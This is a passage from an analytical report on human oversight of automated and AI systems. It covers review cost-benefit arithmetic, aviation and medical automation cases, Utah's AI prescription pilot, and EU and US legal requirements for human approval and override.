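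Part of the loss may come from how researchers run the experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 2024 collection and found that only 10 of its 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people received explanations from the AI but no such feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). When they received both, it tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although the plausible range included zero. No experiment varied the feedback, so the difference might have another cause.

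Trials with doctors fit the general pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three. In the first, from 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 handled patient care better than doctors without it, but took longer and did not clearly outperform the model. The 2026 trial compared an AI that gave its opinion before the doctor with one that gave it afterwards. *From Tool to Teammate* reports gains of 9.9 and 6.8 percentage points over conventional resources, but the doctors were not clearly better than the AI alone. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomised study of 101 doctors, those with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those with conventional resources, even though some never opened it.

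All this is decent evidence that routine human approval lowers average performance where the tool is better than the person. But these averages give trivial and fatal mistakes the same weight, and organisations require approval mainly because of fatal mistakes.

### When review pays for itself

Suppose that the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases and that each wrong action does harm *H*. Without review, the expected harm per case is *eH*. A reviewer misses a share *m* of the wrong recommendations, which leaves a harm of *emH*. The reviewer also rejects a share *f* of the right ones and loses their benefit, *B*, each time. Finally, every review costs *c* in working time and delay. Review is worthwhile if the total with it is lower than the total without it:

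*emH* + (1 − *e*)*fB* + *c* < *eH*

Subtracting *emH* from both sides gives

*e*(1 − *m*)*H* > (1 − *e*)*fB* + *c*

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is what it costs. A joint test measures *m* and *f*.

A tool might be wrong in 2 per cent of cases, and its reviewer might miss 40 per cent of its errors and reject 5 per cent of its correct recommendations. Suppose each wrongly rejected recommendation loses a benefit worth £20,000 and each review costs £2,000. If a wrong action does harm valued at *H*, review prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × *H* = 0.012*H* of harm per case. It costs £2,000 plus an average of 0.98 × 0.05 × £20,000 = £980 in lost benefits. Review is therefore worthwhile only if *H* exceeds £2,980 ÷ 0.012, or about £248,000.

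| Change to the example | Review pays above a harm of |
|---|---|
| None | £248,000 |
| The reviewer never rejects a right recommendation | £167,000 |
| The reviewer misses 80% of errors | £745,000 |
| The reviewer takes a quick look that costs £200 and misses 90% | £590,000 |
| The tool is wrong in only 0.2% of cases | £2.5 million |

The quick look costs a tenth as much as the proper review, but the harm at stake must be more than twice as great to justify it. A company that cuts review time to save money may therefore turn a worthwhile check into a wasteful one. As tools improve, the case for checking every recommendation weakens, even if reviewers stay as alert as before.

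If a wrong recommendation would do less than about £82,000 of harm, this reviewer does more harm than good even if the review is free, because rejecting good recommendations costs more than catching errors saves. Roughly the same thing happens in the experiments where AI alone does best. If every mistake counts the same, adding this reviewer raises the error rate from 2 per cent to 5.7 per cent.

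The formula can also identify which cases to review. If a wrong action does £100,000 of harm, reviewing every case costs more than it saves, but it is worth reviewing those where the tool has more than about a 5 per cent chance of error. A tool that abstains when it is likely to be wrong makes this selection itself, as long as its estimates of its chance of error are accurate.

### Where the rule fails

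Nobody knows the error rate, *e*, when a sensor is loose or a pump is a new make. The 2 per cent figure comes from in-range cases, so using it for others gives a precise result that may not apply to them. The formula also leaves out the information that review produces. If the plant stops checking recommendations, it will not notice when the error rate rises, so it has to keep checking at least a random sample.

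The formula treats harms as if they even out over many cases. A company can offset one needless replacement against a hundred useful ones, but it can't offset a fitter's death that way. A faulty software update could also send the same wrong command to 400 pumps in one night, whereas a tired supervisor usually makes a mistake on only one. The harm could be much more than 400 times that of a single error, because no standby pumps would be left.

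Review often protects people other than those who pay for it. Suppose an accident would cost the company £100,000 and its neighbours £900,000. If the company counts only its own loss, the accident falls below the £248,000 threshold at which review is worth its cost. Including the neighbours' losses brings the total to £1 million, which is clearly above it. The company can't accept that risk on the neighbours' behalf in any case, so the neighbours could reasonably ask for a say in which actions need approval and who gives it.

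### Six actions without approval of each case

| Action | Who approved the class of action | Limits | How a person can stop it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fighter aircraft pulls out of a dive (Auto GCAS) | US Air Force | Acts only when a crash is imminent, then returns control | The pilot can override it or switch it off | Eight pilots saved by mid-2019, by the maker's count |
| An airliner's computer commands a climb or descent (TCAS) | International and national aviation authorities | Vertical manoeuvres, less than a minute before a possible collision | Pilots fly the manoeuvre and may refuse if it is unsafe | Roughly a fivefold cut in collision risk, by European estimates |
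| A Boeing 737 MAX pushes its nose down (MCAS, original version) | Boeing and the FAA | Up to 2.5 degrees of tail movement at a time, repeatedly | Trim switches, then cut-out switches | Two crashes, 346 deaths |
| An AI system sets data-centre cooling | Google | Safety limits set by the operators | Operators can leave AI control at any time | About 30% less energy for cooling, by Google's account |
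| A company updates an AI medical device | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Changes and tests described in an approved plan | The company must hold back a version that fails the tests | Too early for good evidence on patients |
| An AI system renews prescriptions | State of Utah | About 190 medicines, with no new prescriptions or changes of treatment | In the first phase, a doctor approves each renewal | Doctors agreed with 91% of proposed renewals |

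None of the three aircraft systems learns from data, but they raise the same question of authority as an AI tool and have a much longer record.

### Aircraft

Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, says that flying into the ground accounted for 26 per cent of the aircraft's losses and 75 per cent of its pilots' deaths. A pilot who has blacked out can't respond to a warning, let alone approve a manoeuvre. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. At the last moment when recovery is possible, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled his aircraft out of a supersonic dive.

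Its designers put doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot's mission above preventing crashes. It acts so late that it avoids taking over from pilots who are flying low on purpose. This keeps *f*, the share of right actions that someone rejects, very low, because a conscious pilot about to hit a mountain rarely objects to the recovery. Pilots might well have switched off a more cautious system that acted earlier.

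Passenger aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. When two aircraft are on course to collide, their systems coordinate opposite manoeuvres, and one crew hears an order to climb while the other hears an order to descend. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane approached each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss controller, working alone, told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on board.

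German investigators found that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew that rejected good advice was not solely to blame. The controller didn't know what the computers had ordered. The previous year, two Japanese airliners had nearly collided after one crew obeyed a controller instead of TCAS, and about 100 people were injured. The International Civil Aviation Organization has since made clear that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it. Airbus later offered an autopilot that flies the manoeuvre itself unless the pilots disconnect it.

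Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the danger of letting a machine act on a false reading without approval. The aircraft's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The fault resembles the loose sensor on pump 3, except that the false reading on the aircraft triggered an action.

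The approval was also weak. In its early safety assessment, Boeing assumed that MCAS could move the tail surface by 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised this to 2.5 degrees without key FAA officials knowing. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within seconds, but it left MCAS out of their manuals. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the crew of the same aircraft were able to stop MCAS with the cut-out switches and landed safely. The revised version compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time they indicate a stall, and leaves pilots enough control to pull the nose up.

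### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016, an AI system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began recommending cooling settings to data-centre operators. Google reported that this cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. But operators found the recommendations a lot of work to carry out, and in 2018 Google announced that the system now controlled the cooling directly.

Every five minutes, the AI reads thousands of sensors, predicts the effect of different settings and picks those that should use the least energy. It discards actions in which it has low confidence. The data centre's own control system then checks the remaining actions against the operators' limits before carrying them out. If the AI fails or the operators turn it off, ordinary automatic control takes over.

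Savings rose from 12 to about 30 per cent over nine months, by the company's own figures. The operators deliberately set narrow limits, giving up some savings for safety. Cooling suits this arrangement well because a server hall takes minutes to warm up, so people and ordinary controls have time to reverse a bad setting. The next reading also shows whether the last action worked.

### Medical devices that change after approval

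A company that sells an AI medical device in the United States normally needs new permission to change it significantly. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA approves certain changes before the company makes them. In December 2022, Congress confirmed the agency's power to do this, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices two years later.

The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the company will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain software that detects strokes on brain scans so that it also works with a new brand of scanner. The plan could require a sensitivity of at least 92 per cent on scans from the new brand and no loss of sensitivity on scans from the old ones. The company can release a version that passes to hospitals without another application, but it would need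 one for a version that detects a different disease, because that would change what the device is for.

Such a plan authorises changes to the tool, but hospitals that need a doctor's approval before acting on its reading of a scan still need it. Small losses of accuracy can add up over several updates, so the plan should require a comparison of every version with the one the FDA first reviewed.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

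On 6 January 2026, Utah announced an agreement that lets an AI system from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the state waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot excludes pain medicines, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the AI sends renewals in that class straight to the pharmacy, except for uncertain cases, which it refers to a doctor. Even if all 250 were safe, the 3/*n* bound would still allow up to 1.2 per cent of renewals to be unsafe. In a letter of April 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026)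 stressed that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results of the first five months as percentages, which are equivalent to the following counts per 1,000 requests.

| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI proposed renewal (720) | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
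| AI referred the case to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87 (thought this too cautious) |

Without review, the AI would have renewed 65 prescriptions per 1,000 requests that a doctor would have held back. Its true error rate could be lower than the 9 per cent these disagreements suggest, because many of those patients might have come to no harm. It could also be higher, because the doctors worked from information the AI had gathered and could easily have missed whatever it failed to ask. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the doctors were Doctronic's own and that the sample was small. Utah has begun an independent review. In a May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) also examined whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the patient's health record.

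The dispute over who may approve such a class of action was sharper than the dispute over the results. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state kept it running but removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). TechTarget also quotes Michelle Mello of Stanford, who warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an already adopted tool with much less scrutiny.

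Utah seems to have learned from this. In October it announced three more pilots, and one of the companies, Nolla Health, met the board before getting approval. Nolla's app prescribes eight acne creams and gels. A doctor checks the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after they go out, and then reviews at least 10 per cent of prescriptions each month. The other two companies need written permission before they reduce human oversight. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that independent evaluators will assess the products.

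A monthly 10 per cent check would often miss rare errors. If the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and five were wrong, a random check of 100 would have about a 41 per cent chance of including at least one of the five. That may be acceptable for creams whose most likely side effect is dry skin, but it would be a poor safeguard for heart medicines.

### Conditions for pre-authorised action

Auto GCAS and Google's cooling system have several features in common that the original MCAS lacked. They suggest that people should let a machine act without approval of each case only if

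- they have named the class of action and set limits that the tool can't change and nobody can widen without a new assessment;
- tests have established the tool's error rate for that class, and something other than the tool checks its inputs or its proposed action;
- the people nearby know that the system exists and have practised stopping it in the time they would have;
- the equipment returns to a safe state if the tool or a sensor fails; and
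- either people can reverse the action and its effects, or waiting for approval is clearly more dangerous than an occasional wrong action.

Auto GCAS meets the last condition because there is no time to wait for approval, and the cooling system meets it because its actions are easy to reverse. At the pump station, the rule for the standby pump meets it for both reasons. Raising the alarm limit does not meet it, because that decision can wait and may permanently damage a bearing.

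Permission should also shrink when conditions change. Manufacturing Today recommends granting authority separately for each class of decision and reducing it automatically when data quality or the state of production changes. An excellent record on pumps does not justify letting a tool act without approval on valves. If a fitter replaces the vibration sensors with another model, the tool should go back to making recommendations until someone has tested it with the new sensors.

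### Graduated approval and a route to a human

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, has a companion report on AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The companion report favours graduated approval because people cannot approve every step of a long task. They should instead decide at fixed points chosen by risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relax the requirements as an agent proves reliable. Anthropic's study of how people use its agents offers some support. Experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

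Graduated approval is sensible for frequent, minor actions, because a good record soon builds up. It is much weaker for actions that could cause rare disasters, because even a long run without failures can't rule them out. Approval may also be easier to relax than to restore, since the reviewers may have moved to other jobs or lost their skill in the meantime.

In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) focus on the patient rather than the agent's record, and argue that human override should be a structural requirement for AI systems that diagnose patients in sub-Saharan Africa. In Tanzania, software reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in places without a radiologist. In an early evaluation, it gave a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it 84 per cent of the time, which leaves plenty of room for error. Brown and Yamoah object that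 patients don't learn that software read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask a clinician to check it. On this view, no consequential output should be final unless the person it affects can reach a human who can change it.

The two positions can be combined, because graduated approval concerns review before an action and review afterwards can meet Brown and Yamoah's main complaint. Where there is no radiologist, requiring one to approve every result could mean that nobody gets screened. Reviewing results only when patients ask costs far less than reviewing them all. If one patient in 50 asks and each review costs £50, the reviews add an average of £1 per patient.

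A right to ask for human review helps only people who have a reason to ask. A patient with tuberculosis whom the software wrongly clears will probably not question the result, and may infect others. To find such errors, the clinic would have to send a random sample of negative results to a radiologist elsewhere. A later review also comes too late to prevent irreversible harm, so actions that could cause it still need approval beforehand unless waiting would do more harm.

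Some laws already restrict fully automated decisions, but there is little evidence on how well a route to human review works. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 reports and found that professionals kept the final decision wherever the AI dealt with patients in clinical care. None of the reports tested what happens after an AI error, such as whether a patient could get the decision corrected.

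## What the law requires and who answers for the decision

Laws and official guidance settle some of these questions, but not all in the same way. They can be compared by whether a person must make the decision, what that person must be able to do, what testing the maker or user must carry out, and who is liable if someone is harmed. The EU AI Act is the most general of these rules, but it covers fewer tools than one might expect, and its human oversight duties do not apply yet.

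### Which tools the AI Act covers

The oversight duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies a system as high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs a third-party assessment under certain EU laws. A system is also high-risk if its maker intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing people's credit, recruiting staff, or serving as a safety component in the supply of water, gas and electricity.

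The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates do not depend on whether technical standards are ready, and tools already in use before the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private company that buys a tool in 2026 and never significantly changes its design could therefore keep using it without meeting the oversight duties.

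The pump tool at the chemical plant is probably not on the Annex III list, because cooling a private reaction vessel is not a listed use. A city waterworks that bought the same tool would have to check its stated purpose. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that, under the amended Act, a safety component must be intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A system that serves only performance or optimisation does not count. With identical readings and recommendations, the waterworks' tool is probably high-risk if the seller presents it as protection against dangerous failures, but probably not if the seller presents it purely as a way to save on bearings.

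Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a company can't take a tool out of the high-risk class by adding a human approver, because the class depends on the tool's purpose. The person's role matters only as evidence that the tool does minor work, such as preparing documents for someone to examine. Splitting the tool into modules doesn't take it out of the class either. If one module predicts, another recommends and an AI agent carries out the result, the draft treats them as a single system. The guidelines are not binding, and The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft in November.

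### Must a person decide?

The AI Act usually doesn't require a person to approve each output of a high-risk system, but makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A system that acts by itself while a competent person watches, with a working stop button, could comply. The clearest exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on such a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although Article 14 allows exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum work. Under Article 26, police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone solely because a system recognised that person in recorded material.

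The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closer to requiring a human decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

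Because the law covers decisions that are "solely" automated, a bank could try to avoid it by having an employee sign every refusal. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA produced a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Had the court accepted SCHUFA's argument, the agency would have owed applicants no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

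So a recommendation can count in law as the decision. The judgment leaves open how strong the influence must be, and how often people follow the recommendation isn't enough on its own to determine that. Courts can also look at what the human reviewers did. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had little more than a symbolic role in closing some drivers' accounts.

Article 22 protects people from decisions about them, so it does not apply to a plant's decision about whether to replace a bearing. The article may also change. The Commission proposed rewording it in November 2025, and the Council has since agreed a position on simplifying data protection rules, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

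Some American states require a person to make certain adverse decisions. Since July 2026, Arizona's HB 2175 has required an insurer's medical director to review a claim personally before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Insurers can still approve claims automatically. The stricter rule for denials makes sense because a wrong denial can leave a patient untreated, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. In 2026, California adopted a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone. The effect of such a ban, like that of Article 22, depends on how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as made by AI alone.

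A rule requiring human review can fail if it doesn't ensure that the reviewer has enough time. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed denials of over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the report and described the process as a way to speed up payment for routine care.

Aviation has a more finely graded scheme, in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into three levels. At level 1, the system assists a person, for example by recommending a route. At level 2, the person and the system work as a team, and the system may carry out decisions under the person's direction or supervision. At level 3, the system acts with little or no supervision. The person has full authority at level 1 and in the lower half of level 2, but only partial authority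 in the upper half. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only the first two levels, so it gives manufacturers no accepted way to show that a level 3 system is safe.

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It requires realistic testing and, for some autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding, but it does not require a person to approve each target. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. Because the directive is departmental policy rather than a statute, the department can rewrite it without Congress.

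### What the person must be able to do

Article 14 is fairly specific about the abilities of the people who oversee a high-risk system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the maker must enable them to

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse the output, and
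- stop the system in a safe state.

The company that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may endanger people's health or safety, and keep its logs for at least six months.

The duty on automation bias is the weakest of these, because being aware of a bias does little to prevent it. A course in AI literacy did not protect the doctors in the GPT-4o trial from it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, adds that outsiders cannot observe the ability to override a system. An inspector can confirm that a company appointed and trained an overseer, but not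 that the overseer would reject a wrong output.

In US rules on medical software, human review instead helps determine whether software counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals is not a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support the professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

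In January 2026, the FDA set out how it applies these criteria. It recommends that developers explain the software's inputs, method and validation in plain language. It considers urgent decisions unsuitable because a clinician may not have time to review the recommendation, so a tool like the AI Clinician would probably fail the criteria. The agency has relaxed one position since 2022 and now tolerates software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, doctors who saw one recommendation did at least as well as those who saw several, so the experiment gives no reason to object to this change.

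Software that meets all four criteria needs no FDA review before it goes on sale, so the clinician's check replaces the regulator's. This is reasonable only if clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation judge it independently, and in the nursing experiment, misleading percentages still swayed people who could see the patients' data.

| Rule | Must a person decide? | What must the person be able to do? | Required testing | Who answers |
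|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Usually not | Understand, override and stop the system | Tests against metrics set beforehand | The maker and the company using the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, for significant decisions about people, with exceptions | Change the outcome | None in the article | The organisation in charge of the data |
| FDA guidance on advice software | Yes, if the software is to avoid the rules for devices | Review the basis of the advice | No FDA review before sale | Mainly clinicians and hospitals, under malpractice law |
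| Arizona HB 2175 | Yes, for denials on medical necessity | Exercise independent medical judgement | None | The insurer |
| EASA guidance | Depends on the level | Direct or supervise the system | Tests of the model and of its use by people | Not covered |

### Catching wrong recommendations

None of these rules sets a minimum share of wrong recommendations that reviewers must catch, and none expressly requires testing reviewers with wrong advice. EASA's guidance comes closest, because it deals with errors that arise when people and AI work together. PIC/S's draft Annex 22 provides only for monitoring the operator's training and consistency.

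The AI Act may implicitly require makers of high-risk AI systems to test whether people notice the systems' errors. Under Article 9, testing has to show that a system complies with the other requirements in the same part of the Act, including Article 14's requirement that people can oversee it "effectively". A regulator could argue that a maker can't show this without such a test. The maker could reply that Article 14 is about enabling people to oversee the system, so a clear screen, good instructions and a stop button are enough. No court has had to choose between these readings because the duties do not apply yet.

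Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains why ordinary compliance testing is poorly suited to human oversight. An inspector can check a stop button, but overseers' awareness of their own bias is harder to test because it varies with the people, the workload and the day. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but even less specific requirements.

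Technical standards might fill the gap. Companies that follow a harmonised EU standard can presume that they comply with the part of the Act it covers. But according to Arthur Cox, the first such standard covers quality management, not oversight. The Commission also plans guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says many companies treat an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned an overseer. McClune (2026) complains in *AI’s human in the loop means you* that nobody explains how to comply with the requirement or enforce it.

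A regulator could set a numerical rule, such as requiring evidence, at 95 per cent confidence, that supervisors accept fewer than one in five wrong recommendations. In a joint test with 100 independent decisions on wrong recommendations, supervisors would pass only if they accepted 13 or fewer. If their true acceptance rate were 20 per cent, a result that low would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

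Such a rule would also need to limit how often supervisors reject correct recommendations, because a supervisor who rejects everything catches every error. Companies might pass by planting absurd errors, so the regulator would have to insist on errors the tool had actually made. A single threshold for all tools would make little sense, because a tenfold overdose is much easier to notice than a loose sensor. But regulators could require each maker to measure and publish its own figure. The AI Act already requires makers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions.

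Existing user tests are often too small to show how often users accept errors. The FDA's 2016 guidance on medical device usability recommends testing at least 15 people from each user group. Even if all 15 rejected a planted error, up to 18 per cent of users in general might still accept it.

### Green's objection to oversight requirements

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that human oversight requirements can do harm even when everyone obeys them. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that an official be free to depart from the algorithm, and some require that the official's involvement be meaningful.

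His first point is that research suggests people are generally unable to do what these policies expect. They follow bad advice, override good advice and introduce biases of their own. His second is that promising a human safeguard lets an agency adopt a flawed or contested algorithm that it could not otherwise have defended. If the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved it.

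Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why the decision should involve one, and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could reject it.

The doctors in both sepsis experiments oversaw AI quite well, which counts against the first step of Green's argument. But the nursing students did badly, and nobody can tell in advance how well people will oversee a new tool. These mixed results weaken Green's general claim but strengthen the case for his proposal to demand evidence for each case.

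Another reply, from Crootof, Kaminski and Price in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A human may also give reasons, treat the affected person with respect or slow the process down, and they argue that lawmakers should specify which of these they want. This is a good answer for a benefits office, where a claimant may value a hearing even if it rarely changes the result, but it is of little use at the pump station, where approval is meant to keep a bad bearing out of service.

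The AI Act partly avoids the second step of the argument. It requires oversight in addition to its other requirements, and Article 14 is aimed in particular at the risks that remain after a maker has met those. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person does not make a system exempt. Green's objection applies more strongly to the FDA's criteria and PIC/S's draft, because both require less testing of a tool when a human makes the decision. If that person then catches few errors, users get neither the omitted testing nor effective oversight.

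Dropping the oversight requirement while keeping the flawed tool would usually be worse. Green argues that agencies should sometimes not use the tool, and requiring human approval can make it easier for them to avoid asking whether they should.

### The moral crumple zone

The supervisor who signs may also become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

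One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts largely blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. Reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, but years of automated flight had given them little practice flying by hand at that altitude.

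After the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car, in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which was testing the car. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately and supervised its drivers poorly. The criminal case fits the crumple zone pattern even though the driver was at fault, because the pattern requires only that blame stop with the operator when others made the mistake likely.

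The AI Act works against this to some extent, because its duties fall on the companies that make or use high-risk systems and not on the employee they appoint as overseer. Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaching the oversight duties, but fines do not compensate anyone hurt. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that after an accident it will matter how closely people followed the instructions for use. An employer could then blame an overseer for not following instructions that were impossible to follow in the time available.

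Compensation depends on other laws. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims easier, but withdrew it in February 2025. Bauer explains that this leaves a revised Product Liability Directive at EU level, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim from the maker of a defective tool without proving negligence. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume that the tool was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

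Suppose the supervisor approves "continue" on pump 3, the bearing seizes and hot liquid burns a fitter. A claim against the tool's maker might depend on the specified range. If the maker had warned in the instructions that the tool can't detect loose sensors and had told the plant to check them weekly, it would have a fairly good defence, and the plant would have to explain why nobody checked. If the instructions included neither, the tool would look more defective. The directive would not cover the plant's lost production, because it compensates only individuals.

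The supervisor's share of the blame should depend on what she could have known and done. Philosophers commonly hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they understood the situation well enough and their action contributed to it. She bears a good part of the responsibility if she ignored a handheld reading in front of her, but very little, whatever the work permit shows, if she had only 15 seconds and one screen with a steady reading of 1.

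### When the AI removes the unsafe options

Designers can reduce mistakes by limiting the overseer's choices, but the overseer may then feel less responsible. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people who monitored a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short flight videos in which something went wrong, such as a failing camera or bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

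A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one, depending on their group. In the first nine flights, a correct action always remained available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure before they rated their own responsibility.

People with a single available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt they knew less and had contributed less to the outcome. The other three groups did not differ significantly from one another, so having two options preserved the sense of responsibility about as well as having six.

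Accuracy followed the same pattern. Participants with one option chose correctly more often and faster than everyone else, unsurprisingly, since they only had to accept it. Cutting six options to two brought no significant improvement, so the restriction improved safety only when it left participants nothing to decide. The AI always removed the least suitable options first, and perhaps people would have avoided most of those anyway.

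The responsibility that participants stopped feeling did not clearly pass to anyone else. Their ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between groups. The paper is inconsistent about the AI's responsibility. Its abstract reports no change, but its results show a difference between the group with one option and the group with six.

The participants were online volunteers with no real drone at stake, and people can feel less responsible for a decision without being less responsible for it. The AI also made no mistakes in the nine flights that counted towards accuracy. A real tool would sometimes grey out the right action, and a person left with one option could then only accept a wrong action or reject it without an alternative. Rejection was rare in the experiment, at only about 3 per cent of decisions even in the group with a single option.

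Faas and colleagues fear that designers will offer pseudo-choices, in which a person formally chooses but could not have prevented the harm. They also ask whether the law should require a human overseer at all when the safest design leaves that person nothing to decide. At the pump station, engineers can still choose among lower settings when a fixed rule blocks "raise the alarm limit to 15". But if "continue" is the only working button on the supervisor's screen, she has no real choice, and the plant should not name her as the person who answers for the result.
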